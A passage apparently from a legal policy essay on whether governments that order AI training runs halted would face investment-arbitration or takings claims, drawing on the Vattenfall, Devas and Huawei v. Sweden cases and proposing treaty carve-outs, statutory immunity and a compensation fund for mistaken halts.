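After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's parliament brought forward the end of nuclear power, only months after it had extended the lives of the plants. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company with shares in two of them, sought €4.7 billion in arbitration. *Sweden*, a list of cases from the UN's trade agency, UNCTAD, shows that Germany settled for €1.425 billion. The arbitrators then closed the case in November 2021 without ruling on liability. How much the treaty contributed to the settlement is unclear, because Germany's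 constitutional court had already ruled in 2016 that the state owed the companies some compensation for lost output and for investments made in reliance on the extension. A government that urged a developer to build faster and then halted it might face a similar claim, although government encouragement did not help Allied-General.

India lost two arbitrations in which it relied on national security. In 2011 its government cancelled a contract to lease satellite capacity to Devas, an Indian company with foreign investors, saying it needed the radio spectrum for defence and other public purposes. Devas's Mauritian shareholders won about $111 million plus interest in 2020. The arbitrators accepted the security defence for 60% of the spectrum but found that India had expropriated the rest, which it wanted for other uses. Deutsche Telekom won about $93 million plus interest in the other case.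 The treaty in that case allowed restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for essential security, and the arbitrators held that India had not shown that cancellation was necessary. India has fought enforcement of both awards, and in 2022 its Supreme Court upheld an order winding up Devas for fraud.

The wording of the security exception therefore matters a good deal. The 2012 US model investment treaty protects any measure that a government "considers necessary" for its essential security, which leaves arbitrators little to review beyond good faith. The treaty gives the same protection to measures that carry out obligations to maintain international peace and security. A halt finding by the Security Council would fit that wording well, but a finding by a new AI body might not.

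Huawei's claim against Sweden could produce the first ruling on a security ban in a major technology market. Sweden excluded Huawei equipment from new 5G networks and told operators to phase it out of older ones by 2025. Huawei is seeking 5.2 billion kronor (about $569 million) for alleged unfair treatment, discrimination and indirect expropriation. UNCTAD lists the case as pending, and ICSID's *Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. v. Kingdom of Sweden, Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) records that the hearing ended on 5 December 2024.

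### How much would an international finding help the state?

A halt finding would help a government most in arbitration. In the lindane and tobacco cases, evidence from outside the country made it difficult to argue that the government had invented a danger to favour somebody else. India had difficulty because only some of its reasons for cancelling the contract concerned security. A finding would give a government a single reason that was on record before it issued the order.

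Investors would challenge the finding itself, probably as protectionist. A government that halted a foreign-owned developer but ignored a finding against a local one would have great difficulty defending itself, because the second finding would prove that the two companies were in a similar position.

The finding would matter less in an American takings case. The Takings Clause requires compensation for a taking even when the government had a good reason for it, so proving that the danger was real does not remove the duty to pay. At most, the finding would strengthen the government's argument about the character of its action, by helping to show that officials had not singled out one developer.

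If later evidence shows that the model was safe and the body withdraws its finding, the government should not become liable for that reason alone, because judges and arbitrators usually assess a measure by what officials knew when they took it. Keeping the halt in place after the withdrawal would be much harder to defend.

### Carve-outs, immunity and a fund

Negotiators could exclude investment claims in the halt treaty itself. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, already lets members block investor claims over tobacco controls. A halt treaty could do the same for orders that carry out a published finding, while still allowing claims that a government had halted foreign companies but spared its own. The exclusion would work only between countries that joined, so an investor from a country outside the halt treaty could still sue under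 an older investment treaty. This is a reason to include the main financial centres as well as the countries with developers.

Congress cannot remove a constitutional right to compensation by granting the government statutory immunity, but it could usefully protect other companies. A cloud provider would have one less reason to hesitate if it could not be sued for breach of contract after cutting off a training run on official orders. Immunity for the government, however, would leave developers to pay for official mistakes, so they would fight the statute harder.

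A compensation fund could cover mistaken halts. The United States already pays farmers for animals that officials destroy to control disease, partly because farmers who expect payment are more willing to report an outbreak. A developer that expects payment would likewise be more willing to disclose an alarming test result. Paying in full for every halt would go too far, because a developer that bore none of the cost of a dangerous run would have less reason to avoid one.

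A compensation fund could pay for idle hardware, but not lost profit, when a judge cancels a halt order or the international body finds that it made an error. Developers that hid test results or ignored the order would get nothing. If idle hardware costs $5 million a day, the fund would pay $35 million for an order that a judge canceled after a week, and up to $450 million for a mistaken 90-day halt. A 1% levy on very large training runs would raise $10 million from a billion-dollar run, so it would take 45 such runs to cover one 90-day mistake. Congress would probably have to guarantee the fund in its early years.
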